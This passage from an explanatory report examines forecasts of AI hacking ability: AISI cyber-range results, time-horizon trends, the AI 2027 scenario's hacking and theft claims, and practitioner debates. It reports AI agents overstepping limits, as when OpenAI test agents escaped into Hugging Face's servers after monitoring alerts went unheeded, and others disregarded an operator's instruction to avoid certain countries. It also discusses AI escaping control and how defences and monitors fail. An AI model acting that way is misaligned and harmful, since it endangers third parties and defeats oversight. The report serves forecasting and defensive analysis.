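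The newer models were also far better than the trend implied, even under the same conditions. An 80% horizon that started at 16 minutes and doubled every 4.7 months would reach about 48 minutes in May 2026. If the true starting point was four times as high, the horizon would reach about three hours. Yet by then Mythos Preview was solving every task of eight hours or more with the usual 2.5 million tokens.

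The range result also used a lower standard of success. The trend was for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, whereas Mythos Preview completed the range in 30% of its runs. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as on the curve in the earlier example, going from 80% to 30% takes 3.2 doublings. Subtracting them moves the forecast from March 2028 to about December 2026.

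Mythos Preview could also use up to 100 million tokens per run on the range, 40 times the limit for the narrow tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it received ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings of the horizon, as much as ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate.

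If every fivefold increase in tokens had the effect that Lyptus found, 40 times as many tokens would add about four doublings. Together with the 3.2 from the lower success rate, that would be more than the 6.2 needed to explain the whole gap. Sonnet 4.5 should then have completed the range in at least three runs out of ten. AISI gave it five runs with 100 million tokens, and it completed none.

One likely reason is that older models gain less from extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that these models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so with more tokens they mostly kept failing.

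The range is also harder than its length suggests, because a model has to connect many steps across different machines. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30% chance of completing them all would require a 96.3% chance of success at each one. Raising that to 98.4% would double the overall success rate to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry some of them, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate, which a horizon based on short tasks doesn't capture well.

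### Later results on the ranges

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer network that runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so its failure to complete the range was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version completed the range in May.

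| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs, 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's May results | Not completed in the first test |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took GPT-5.5's first result as a sign that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. Because two companies' models performed similarly, Mythos Preview is less likely to have been a fluke. The exact success rates are weaker evidence, since three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the rise from three to six could be partly luck. Completing "Cooling Tower" for the first time is better evidence that the newer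 version had improved.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI also measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones. On the narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 before stalling. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

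If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the models GLM-5.2 had matched all came out before the large improvement in April. Price would not be much of an obstacle. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, however. At $85 a run, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost about $283 per completed attack.

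### How much work a real intrusion takes

Forecasting intrusions with the formula requires a value for T, the amount of skilled human work in an intrusion. Published reports rarely give that figure.

Reports more often give how long an AI system ran, such as the three hours or less that some ARTEX attackers needed to gain privileged access. A person might have needed 20 hours for work that the agents did in three, so three hours is the wrong value for T.

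The time an intruder spends inside a network can have the opposite problem, because much of it is waiting. In the hypothetical attack on the accountancy firm, the attacker might do six hours of work but wait nine days for an administrator to log in and reveal a password. An investigator would record an intrusion of more than nine days, but only the six hours belong in the formula. Better AI could shorten the six hours without making the administrator log in any sooner.

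Criminals have already removed some of this waiting. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) reports Mandiant figures on attacks in which one group breaks in and passes its access to another. The median time before the handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as groups formed partnerships instead of selling access on underground markets. Defenders now have less time to respond, although the hacking may not have become faster or more skilful.

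Parallel work causes another difficulty, because METR's horizon measures serial work, in which one step follows another. Klein thought the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported would have needed ten people without AI. If each had worked ten eight-hour days, they would have spent 800 hours in all, or about 27 hours on each of roughly 30 targets. Using 800 hours instead of 27 adds 4.9 doublings and delays the forecast by 23 months at 4.7 months each, even though no single intrusion needed 800 hours of work.

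Even one intrusion can be divided among many agents. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could have done up to 50,000 agent-hours of work over three days. That total doesn't show the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, or how much of the work the agents duplicated.

### Networks without defenders

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so even a perfect run leaves out the first stage of an intrusion. This matters less when the attacker already has a stolen password. A bigger limitation is that nobody defends the simulated networks, and models are not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The networks also contain vulnerabilities by design. For these reasons, AISI limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks.

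Suppose each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and remove the attacker. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be 0.95³², or 19%. A model that completed the undefended range in 60% of its runs would then complete the defended one in about 12%. Slower, quieter methods might lower the risk at each step but require more steps.

A 12% success rate could still be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit. Against 20 similar networks, the chance of at least one success would be more than 90%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders benefit because attacks take time and they can watch their own networks, while attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when.

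RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that AI can also help defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure. RAND's research also shows how quickly AI became more useful to attackers. In its study, people with little or no security background found the harder hacking exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Later agents made all of those exercises solvable for users without security expertise.

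In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges, but the ranges in its July comparison still had none. OpenAI's published trials of Astra did not include a defended company network either.

AISI also tested models on a real computer system of its own and found that one model could chain five steps into an attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack path. The attack started from a legitimate user's access, so it tested movement inside a system but not the initial break-in.

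The attack on Hugging Face was closer to a test against a defended organisation, and it is strong evidence that agents can get through real defences at least once. But nobody has published how many other organisations the same agents could have broken into, so forecasters can't calculate a success rate from this attack.

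## Cyberattacks in written scenarios of advanced AI

Researchers can estimate when AI will manage a hacking task of a given length by extending a trend, but the trend can't show who will use that ability or how governments will react. Some forecasters have tried to answer those questions with scenarios, which are dated stories of how AI might develop. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025.

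Other scenarios contain fewer predictions that can be checked. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) covered chatbots and propaganda in much more depth than hacking. The AI Futures Project credits it with four main successes, including export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, but none concerns cyberattacks. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, predicted more specifically that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but successful spies keep quiet, so the public record isn't enough to tell whether he was right. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, but they call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

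### How hacking improves in *AI 2027*

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, and the same training that teaches it to program and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker". By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, could break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. A month later, officials learn that Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and that thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once.

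*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story, quantified this progress using Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from four professional hacking contests, and a 50% time horizon that Dean called the hacking horizon. He measured the horizon in the working time of a top team of five people and required that the AI cost no more than the team. A five-hour horizon therefore represents 25 hours of human work, so Dean's horizons look shorter than those based on a single expert. The doubling times in the table follow from his figures.

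| Date | OpenBrain's best model | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Existing models | 40% | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | Agent-1 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | Improved Agent-1 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | Agent-3 | | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | | 400 hours | 1 month |
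| December 2027 | Agent-5 | | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

The hardest Cybench exercise took the fastest human team about 25 hours. Contestants know that a solution exists, but a team attacking a real target might have to try about five approaches before one works. Dean therefore divided 25 hours by five, which gave a five-hour horizon for a perfect Cybench score. The factor of five is a guess, and changing it would change the later figures.

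Cybench can't measure progress beyond 100%, so for 2027 Dean assumed that hacking ability would improve faster as AI research sped up. In the story, research goes from twice its normal speed in December 2026 to 1,000 times a year later. His doubling times for 2025 and 2026 are close to the roughly five months that researchers have measured. The two-week doubling time for late 2027 depends entirely on AI speeding up its own development.

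Programming skill helps with hacking because finding a flaw often means reading code, and an exploit is usually a small program. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gave AI's quick progress at coding as one reason hacking would frighten people before bioterrorism did. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, also linked building software to breaking it after speaking to more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI. Programming skill helps less with the rest of an intrusion, which may depend on a stolen password or on staying unnoticed.

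### Theft and sabotage

The story also predicts theft and attacks, which depend on more than what a model can do. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to copy about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks, but Dean expected American sabotage to be slowing DeepCent's research by 40% in December.

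Whether such a theft succeeds depends on the developer's security, which Dean rated on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level 2 can reliably stop professional hackers who spend up to $10,000 on an attack. At level 3 it can stop major criminal groups and disloyal employees with up to $1 million, and at level 5 it can stop the most capable governments with up to $1 billion. OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026 and reaches level 3 by mid-year.

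Dean based some of his estimates on polls at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a government would "most likely" steal a leading US company's model weights before 2030. Someone who thought the chance of theft was 55% could have agreed, so the result does not imply a 78% chance. People who attend such workshops may also be more worried than other security professionals.

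### Scoring the claims

The table covers the main cyber claims up to February 2027, with the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Claim | Date in the scenario | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 is "a good hacker" | Late 2025 | Capability | Right |
| Best model scores 80% on Cybench | December 2025 | Capability | About right |
| Leading developer's security is at level 2 | Early 2026 | Theft | Plausible |
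| DeepCent is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Capability | About right on AISI's cyber tests |
| Leading developer's security reaches level 3 | Mid-2026 | Theft | Doubtful, and hard to check |
| Minor sabotage through poisoned training data | 2026 | Attack | Impossible to judge from public evidence |
| Best model has a five-hour horizon | December 2026 | Capability | Probably reached early |
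| Agent-2 nearly matches the best human hackers | February 2027 | Capability | Apparently reached early |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | Theft | Open |
| US attacks DeepCent's systems | February 2027 | Attack | Open |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that AI was very strong at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well it hacked alone. Lawfare describes a case that supports a more favorable judgment, in which an attacker gave models from late 2025 only vague instructions and let Claude look for vulnerabilities, write exploit code and collect data.

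Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.5% on Cybench by late September 2025. If Dean's predicted score had risen steadily through the year, it would have reached that level in about mid-November. The comparison is rough, because Dean limited what the AI could spend and was predicting the score of the best model inside any company, which may have been better than Sonnet.

The evidence on AI laboratories' security is mostly opinion. In the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), experts said many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up, which fits level 2. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, still described a weak security culture in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, recorded after the Hugging Face break-in. These accounts make level 3 by mid-2026 doubtful. But the escape of OpenAI's agents began inside the company's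 systems, so it doesn't show whether a criminal group could have broken in and taken the weights.

### Hacking against the average pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. They first averaged the results within categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gave 75%. In July the group raised its overall estimate to about 75%, based on a new judgement rather than a switch to the simple average.

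Their discussion includes no cyber benchmark, although Dean had predicted Cybench scores. The available evidence suggests that AI hacking ability advanced faster than the average, and even faster than the story predicted. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a better hacker than all but the most skilled people. That closely matches the description of Agent-2, which appears ten months later in the story. If progress since publication had run at 65% of the story's pace, such a model would have arrived in February 2028.

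Anthropic was judging its own model, but an outside test supports its assessment. Dean's figures imply that AI would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 20 hours in about mid-November 2026. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour range in six of ten runs six months before that date. However, one undefended range is only a rough guide to performance on all tasks of that length.

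Programming had also kept closer to the predicted pace than the average had. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in a faulty graph they had first published. This fits the idea that hacking improves with programming. The average was lower partly because AI had sped up research much less than they expected.

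That shortfall is a reason to doubt the predictions for late 2027, even though hacking was ahead of schedule in 2026. Dean's 400-hour horizon requires AI research to run at 25 times its normal speed, and the 200,000-hour horizon requires 1,000 times.

### What the detail adds and what it costs

A written scenario can explain why an event would happen, which a bare forecast that China will steal an American model by 2030 leaves out. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 gets better at hacking as its programming improves, and its abilities make it valuable to both the American and Chinese governments. China then uses its spies to steal it before OpenBrain can improve its security. A reader who rejects one of these steps can see which later events depend on it.

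Detail also lets readers check whether an event is feasible. The stolen file in the story is about three terabytes, but Dean's table lists leading models at eight to ten terabytes around that time. If the file were ten terabytes, each of the 25 servers would have to send 400 gigabytes instead of roughly 100. At one gigabyte per second, that would take about seven minutes instead of two, so the thieves could still finish within two hours.

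But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a chain has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. People often find a detailed story more believable than the bare claim inside it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Readers can also miss how uncertain a single step is. In the story, the White House finds out about the theft of a leading model almost at once. In the group's own poll, ten security professionals gave a 46.9% chance that, if a government stole such a model in 2027, the US government would find out within a month.

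Eli Lifland, a co-author, answered this objection in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. When they started writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, so he thought slower and faster progress equally likely. By publication, the authors' medians were later than the story's timeline, though 2027 was the year they thought most likely for human-level AI.

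This is a fair defence of the method, but the scenario's website had also given readers some reason to treat the story as a central forecast. It gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal and called the pace of progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess", while warning that progress could be up to five times slower or faster.

Long stories also have many chances to be partly right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credited *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model that came under US export controls in June 2026. In the story, the government adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract and sends in military staff after the theft. Both cases involve a government intervening over a powerful model, but the causes and measures were different, so the story deserves little credit for predicting the fight.

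According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relayed a Guardian article, the scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, argued that real-world inertia would delay sweeping change. That is probably true for hospitals or ministries that must decide to adopt AI, but it applies less to hacking, because attackers don't need an institution's permission and slow institutions leave old flaws unpatched for longer.

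A rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, said that "nothing particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a counterexample, but the forecast never defined "scary", which makes it much harder to prove wrong than *AI 2027*.

### What the scenarios foresaw and missed

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that hacking would be among the first AI skills to alarm governments, and that a developer would hold back a model partly because of its hacking ability. The scenario's fictional developer, OpenBrain, does this in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. VandeHei and Allen reported in November 2026 that the White House had only recently begun to focus on imminent cyber risks, about three months before officials do so in the scenario.

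The story's largest omission was ordinary crime. Up to September 2027, its cyberattacks are between governments and AI companies, and no criminals use cheap models against banks or hospitals. In 2026, such attacks were among the most common that officials described. Lawfare noted that by then the attacker in its example could have done the same work with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

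Dean did consider AI systems that escape human control. He gave OpenBrain's best model a 1% chance in December 2026 of taking over part of its own data centre, and less than 1% of copying itself elsewhere. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers in July and gained full control of one system. Neither of Dean's events closely matches this, and he had no estimate for agents that break into an unrelated company while trying to pass a test.

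## How the forecasts compare, and why security practitioners still disagree

Three more forecasts date from 2026. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in March, Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, predicted that coding agents would "drastically alter" exploit development within a few months. On 24 March, Brad Medairy of the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said that leading models were already turning zero-days into weapons and that another wave of such attacks would come in 30 to 60 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026). In November, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates said it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance that a cyberattack would disrupt the economy within a year, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru (2026).

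The table gives outcomes as of early December 2026. "Too early" means the forecast date passed before the event happened, and "too late" means the event happened before the forecast date.

| Forecaster | Event, with nearest milestone | Date forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 2016 | AI routinely beats human hacking teams (discovery, exploitation) | About 2026 | A guess | Untested |
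| Cylance survey, 2017 | Hackers use AI for attacks (none) | Mid-2018 | "High possibility" | Too early, if read as a prediction |
| Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Attackers automate hacking (exploitation) | Early 2023 | "Plausible" | Untestable |
| Aksela and colleagues, 2022 | AI helps attackers find flaws (discovery) | 2024–2027 | None | Probably right |
| Aksela and colleagues, 2022 | AI plans whole campaigns (intrusion) | After 2027 | None | Too late |
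| NCSC, January 2024 | AI still gives little or no help inside networks (intrusion) | January 2026 | None | Wrong; help came sooner |
| Mandia, April 2025 | AI agents enable an attack (intrusion, in part) | About April 2026 | None | Right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI nearly matches the best human hackers (exploitation) | February 2027 | None for this event | Apparently too late |
| NCSC, May 2025 | AI helps attackers exploit known flaws (exploitation) | 2027 | At least 95% | Right |
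| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks (intrusion) | 2027 | 25–35% | Open; depends on "advanced" |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | A new model reaches High (exploitation or intrusion) | None | "Could" | Untestable; OpenAI treated a model as High 57 days later |
| AISI's trend, extended from February 2026 | AI completes a 20-hour network attack (intrusion, in part) | March 2028 | None; AISI did not offer it as a forecast | Too late |
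| Medairy, March 2026 | New wave of AI-built zero-day attacks (exploitation) | Late April to late May 2026 | None | Unconfirmed |
| Ptacek, March 2026 | Agents transform exploit development (discovery, exploitation) | "Next few months" | "Locked in" | Right about finding flaws; open for hardened targets |
| Amodei, May 2026 | Chinese models match Mythos Preview (discovery, exploitation) | November 2026 to May 2027 | None | Open |
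| Horne, June 2026 | AI attack through a known flaw in old British infrastructure (exploitation) | 2028 | 80–90% | Open |
| Google, November 2026 | Sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks (intrusion) | February to May 2027 | None | Open |
| Bridgewater, November 2026 | Attack that disrupts the economy, with or without AI (none) | November 2027 | One in three | Open |

Google announced a criminal zero-day exploit on 11 May, 48 days after Medairy spoke and within his forecast period. But one exploit does not amount to a wave, and the criminals may never have used it.

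### What the errors have in common

The date a forecast was made explains its error better than the milestone it predicted. The 2017 survey was years too early, while the four forecasts that proved too late were all made after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Part of this pattern arises because a forecast for 2027 or later can already have proved too late but not yet too early. Three of the four are for 2027 or later, so the table would lean towards "too late" even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

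Three of the four also concern all or part of an intrusion. Forecasters tended to assume that moving through a network would need human experts for longer, or that the model would have to run inside the malware. Mandia's forecast is an exception, although he predicted only that agents would enable an attack, not run all of it.

A forecaster's commercial interest is a poor guide to how accurate the forecast was. Cylance was selling AI-based protection when its survey pointed to attacks within a year, and Medairy's company had just launched a cyber defence product. But people at security companies also erred in the other direction by underestimating AI, as Aksela and colleagues and Neil Thacker of Netskope did. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, underestimated AI in 2024 but was right about known flaws in 2025.

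Vague wording makes errors harder to see, but it doesn't make forecasts consistently too fast or too slow. Only four of the 18 rows give a probability, even if the NCSC's phrases are counted as probabilities, and three of those four forecasts have not been resolved yet. Precise forecasts can also be wrong. *AI 2027* made detailed, dated claims about hacking, which mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

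### What practitioners expect next

The broadest recent sample of opinion is informal. According to 72news.ru, Axios spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who agreed that attacks on companies and infrastructure would become constant and more destructive over the next 18 months. That prediction is too vague to be proved wrong. Bridgewater's estimate is more useful because it has a number and a deadline, and the fund loses money if the estimate is badly wrong.

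Surveys of practitioners mostly measure their impressions. *The Attack That Runs Itself* (Cole, 2026) cites one in which 87% of security professionals said they were seeing more AI-driven threats, but this doesn't tell us when they expect any milestone to be reached. In a structured elicitation, researchers would define one event, ask each expert separately how likely it is to happen by each of several dates, and report the spread of answers.

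Bruce Schneier's view changed in less than a year. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024), he wrote that AIs "aren't very good at it yet", then added a line because Google had just announced the SQLite flaw. Eleven months later, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote that agents were improving "faster than most of us expected" and sometimes surpassed elite hackers. Schneier told Harvard Magazine, in *Prepare for AI Hackers*, that AI progress is "discontinuous". If he is right, forecasters who assume a smooth trend will keep getting the most important dates wrong.

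### From finding flaws to breaking hardened targets

Ptacek thinks exploits will follow quickly because a model can test its own work. He describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic uses a short script to run Claude Code once for each source file in a project. Each time, Carlini tells the model that it is in a hacking contest and asks it to find an exploitable flaw, starting with that file. He then uses a second run to try to verify each report. Because each run starts with a different file, it takes a different route through the code and is less likely to find the same flaw as the others. Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%.

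He expects agents to get past layered defences in the same way, because to an agent each layer is "an iterated version of the same problem". A week later, Jericho (2026) largely agreed in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*.

Carlini's results on Linux support the claim about discovery. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he said he had never before found a remotely exploitable memory flaw in the Linux kernel and now had several. But InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a person still had to check hundreds of other possible crashes, so Ptacek's near-perfect rate doesn't seem to apply to all of Carlini's runs.

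Ptacek's own colleagues raised the best objections. One expected hardened memory, sandboxes and virtual machines to keep exploitation difficult even when flaws were easy to find. Another thought agents would produce working zero-days for almost everything, but pointed out that experts have never written down many advanced techniques, so models may not have learned them. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, was more sceptical about the evidence. He said in a discussion recorded in May (Garrison, 2026, *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development*) that Anthropic had published too little to show how far Mythos Preview improved on its earlier model, Opus.

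One comparison suggests a large improvement. Claranet (2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced two on the same benchmark. Opus's two worked only because the test version lacked the browser's sandbox, and the same is probably true of the 181, many of which may also use the same few flaws. OpenAI's trials of Astra against a hardened browser are closer to what Ptacek predicted, but OpenAI ran them itself with help from experts.

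The Good Men Project's *The Time to Close the Cyberattack Door Is Shrinking Fast* says that disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August and that attackers exploited 0.23% of them. The average number of flaws exploited each month still rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. The low percentage could mean that exploits are hard to build or that most of the flaws aren't worth attacking.

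An outside tester could settle much of this disagreement by giving a model a fully updated browser with every protection switched on, then counting the distinct flaws it exploits to take control of the computer.

### Whether results on undefended ranges carry over

Hutchins expects defenders to catch these attacks. He argues that attackers use familiar techniques even when they exploit a new flaw, or zero-day. In heap spraying, for example, an exploit fills the computer's memory with repeated requests in the hope of controlling a particular address. He called this "very, very detectable". He also thinks faster attacks would make little difference if software shut them down without waiting for a person.

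Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, replied that the industry had "kind of failed" at detecting attacks by their behaviour, because such systems raise too many false alarms. Many products still look for one specific exploit. Hutchins conceded that companies often lacked good detection, but thought they had no reason to build it while zero-days were rare.

Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), emphasised what models had already done. "It was a system that hacked," he said of the model that completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. But AISI ran that test on a network without defenders.

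The events before the Hugging Face break-in support both Hutchins and Notch. The agents were as noisy as Hutchins would expect, but the alarms did not stop them. According to OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the test environment on 27 June, and staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, staff confirmed that agents had seized administrator rights on an internal package server, but they missed the importance of the messages the agents were exchanging. The agents reached Hugging Face six days later.

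Google's November findings also fit his view for now. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google as saying that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity".

Hutchins had seen no evidence that attacks were getting faster, but the security company Palo Alto Networks has published some. In its figures, the fastest 25% of attackers took just over an hour to steal data in 2025, compared with almost five hours in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*. A security team that needed 90 minutes to respond would have been in time for those attackers in 2024 but not in 2025. An automatic response would have been in time in both years, so the two men disagree partly about how many companies have automatic responses.

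The most direct test would be to run the same model on the same cyber range with and without defenders, and to publish how often it completed the attack, how soon it set off an alarm and what happened after the alarm.

### The decisions people still make

Schneier wrote in CyberScoop's *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), adapted from his August speech, that AIs find and exploit flaws in code "largely autonomously". Researchers at the security company Symantec similarly concluded from an attack agent they captured that an operator could "hand the model a goal and let it work". Notch was worried about AI but accepted in May that high-end exploitation needs a very sophisticated attacker.

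Both sides have overstated how much their evidence proves. Adkins and colleagues wrote that the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case had automated "the entire cyberattack process", but Anthropic later said people had remained very much in the loop. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, an agent that Symantec caught with a decoy had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. The decoy didn't run those tools, so the agent's instructions show what its operator intended but not what the agent could achieve.

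The August campaign against PaperCut, the print-management product, is stronger evidence. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites GreyNoise's finding that one operator directed a few hundred agents running a cheap open-weight model. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for the two newly disclosed flaws and obtained a list of targets. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries.

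The operator seems to have contributed mainly by choosing a widely used product with recently disclosed flaws, which takes little expertise. The operator also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they didn't follow that instruction. The decisions left to people may therefore be easy to make and still fail to control what happens. This campaign doesn't show that the same would hold against a well-defended target, where choosing when to wait or stay quiet may matter much more.

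Some arguments about human involvement are about who is to blame. enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* summarises a Washington Post article about an attack described by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. More than 30 AI agents overwhelmed a company's defences, stole its data and locked its files in 14 minutes. The article stressed that people had used the tools to commit a robbery. That makes those people responsible, but it doesn't show that they did any of the difficult work.

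Researchers could measure how hard the decisions left to people are by giving novices and experts the same attack framework and simulated targets. If the two groups did about equally well, those decisions would not be the hard part of an attack.

### Whether attackers need autonomy

Hutchins argues that most criminals don't need exploits, because they can persuade people to hand over their passwords. He estimated from Expel's logs that about 99% of attacks involved stolen identities, phishing or something similar. He did not expect criminals to turn to zero-days or n-days "anytime soon". TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* and ISACA's *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos* also argue that familiar weaknesses matter more to most organisations.

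A breach of the education platform Canvas shows how little skill an attack can take. In *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, Schmitter (2026) writes that in April a criminal group got in through a known flaw, exposing 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. The group used the flaw again eight days later because nobody had fixed it.

Notch agreed that stolen passwords were still easier, but expected attackers to switch methods when prices changed. Ptacek made the same argument in more detail. Elite attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets such as browsers and ignore printers and routers, so banks and hospitals could leave those devices poorly protected. He argued that cheap agents can attack everything, so attackers would no longer overlook these devices. Five months after he wrote this, the PaperCut campaign attacked print servers, and half of its victims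 were schools.

An exploit is more worthwhile when attackers use it against many organisations, because the cost per victim falls. One that cost $2,000 to build and run would rarely be worth using against a single school, but across 395 organisations it would cost about $5 each.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches is also evidence against the 99% estimate. Jones writes in *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk* that exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in 19 years, at 31% of breaches. Hutchins based the estimate on attacks that one company saw, while Verizon counted successful breaches, so both figures could be roughly right. The agents of 2026 probably didn't cause the change, because the report mostly covers the period before they spread.

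The claim that stolen passwords suffice is a strong argument that attackers don't need new exploits, but a weak argument that agents won't matter, because agents can test stolen passwords too. The attacks that Britain's NCSC described in the autumn of 2026 combined AI with these old weaknesses. Breach reports would help resolve the disagreement if they recorded separately how the attacker got in and whether an agent did the work.

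### Whether anyone would notice

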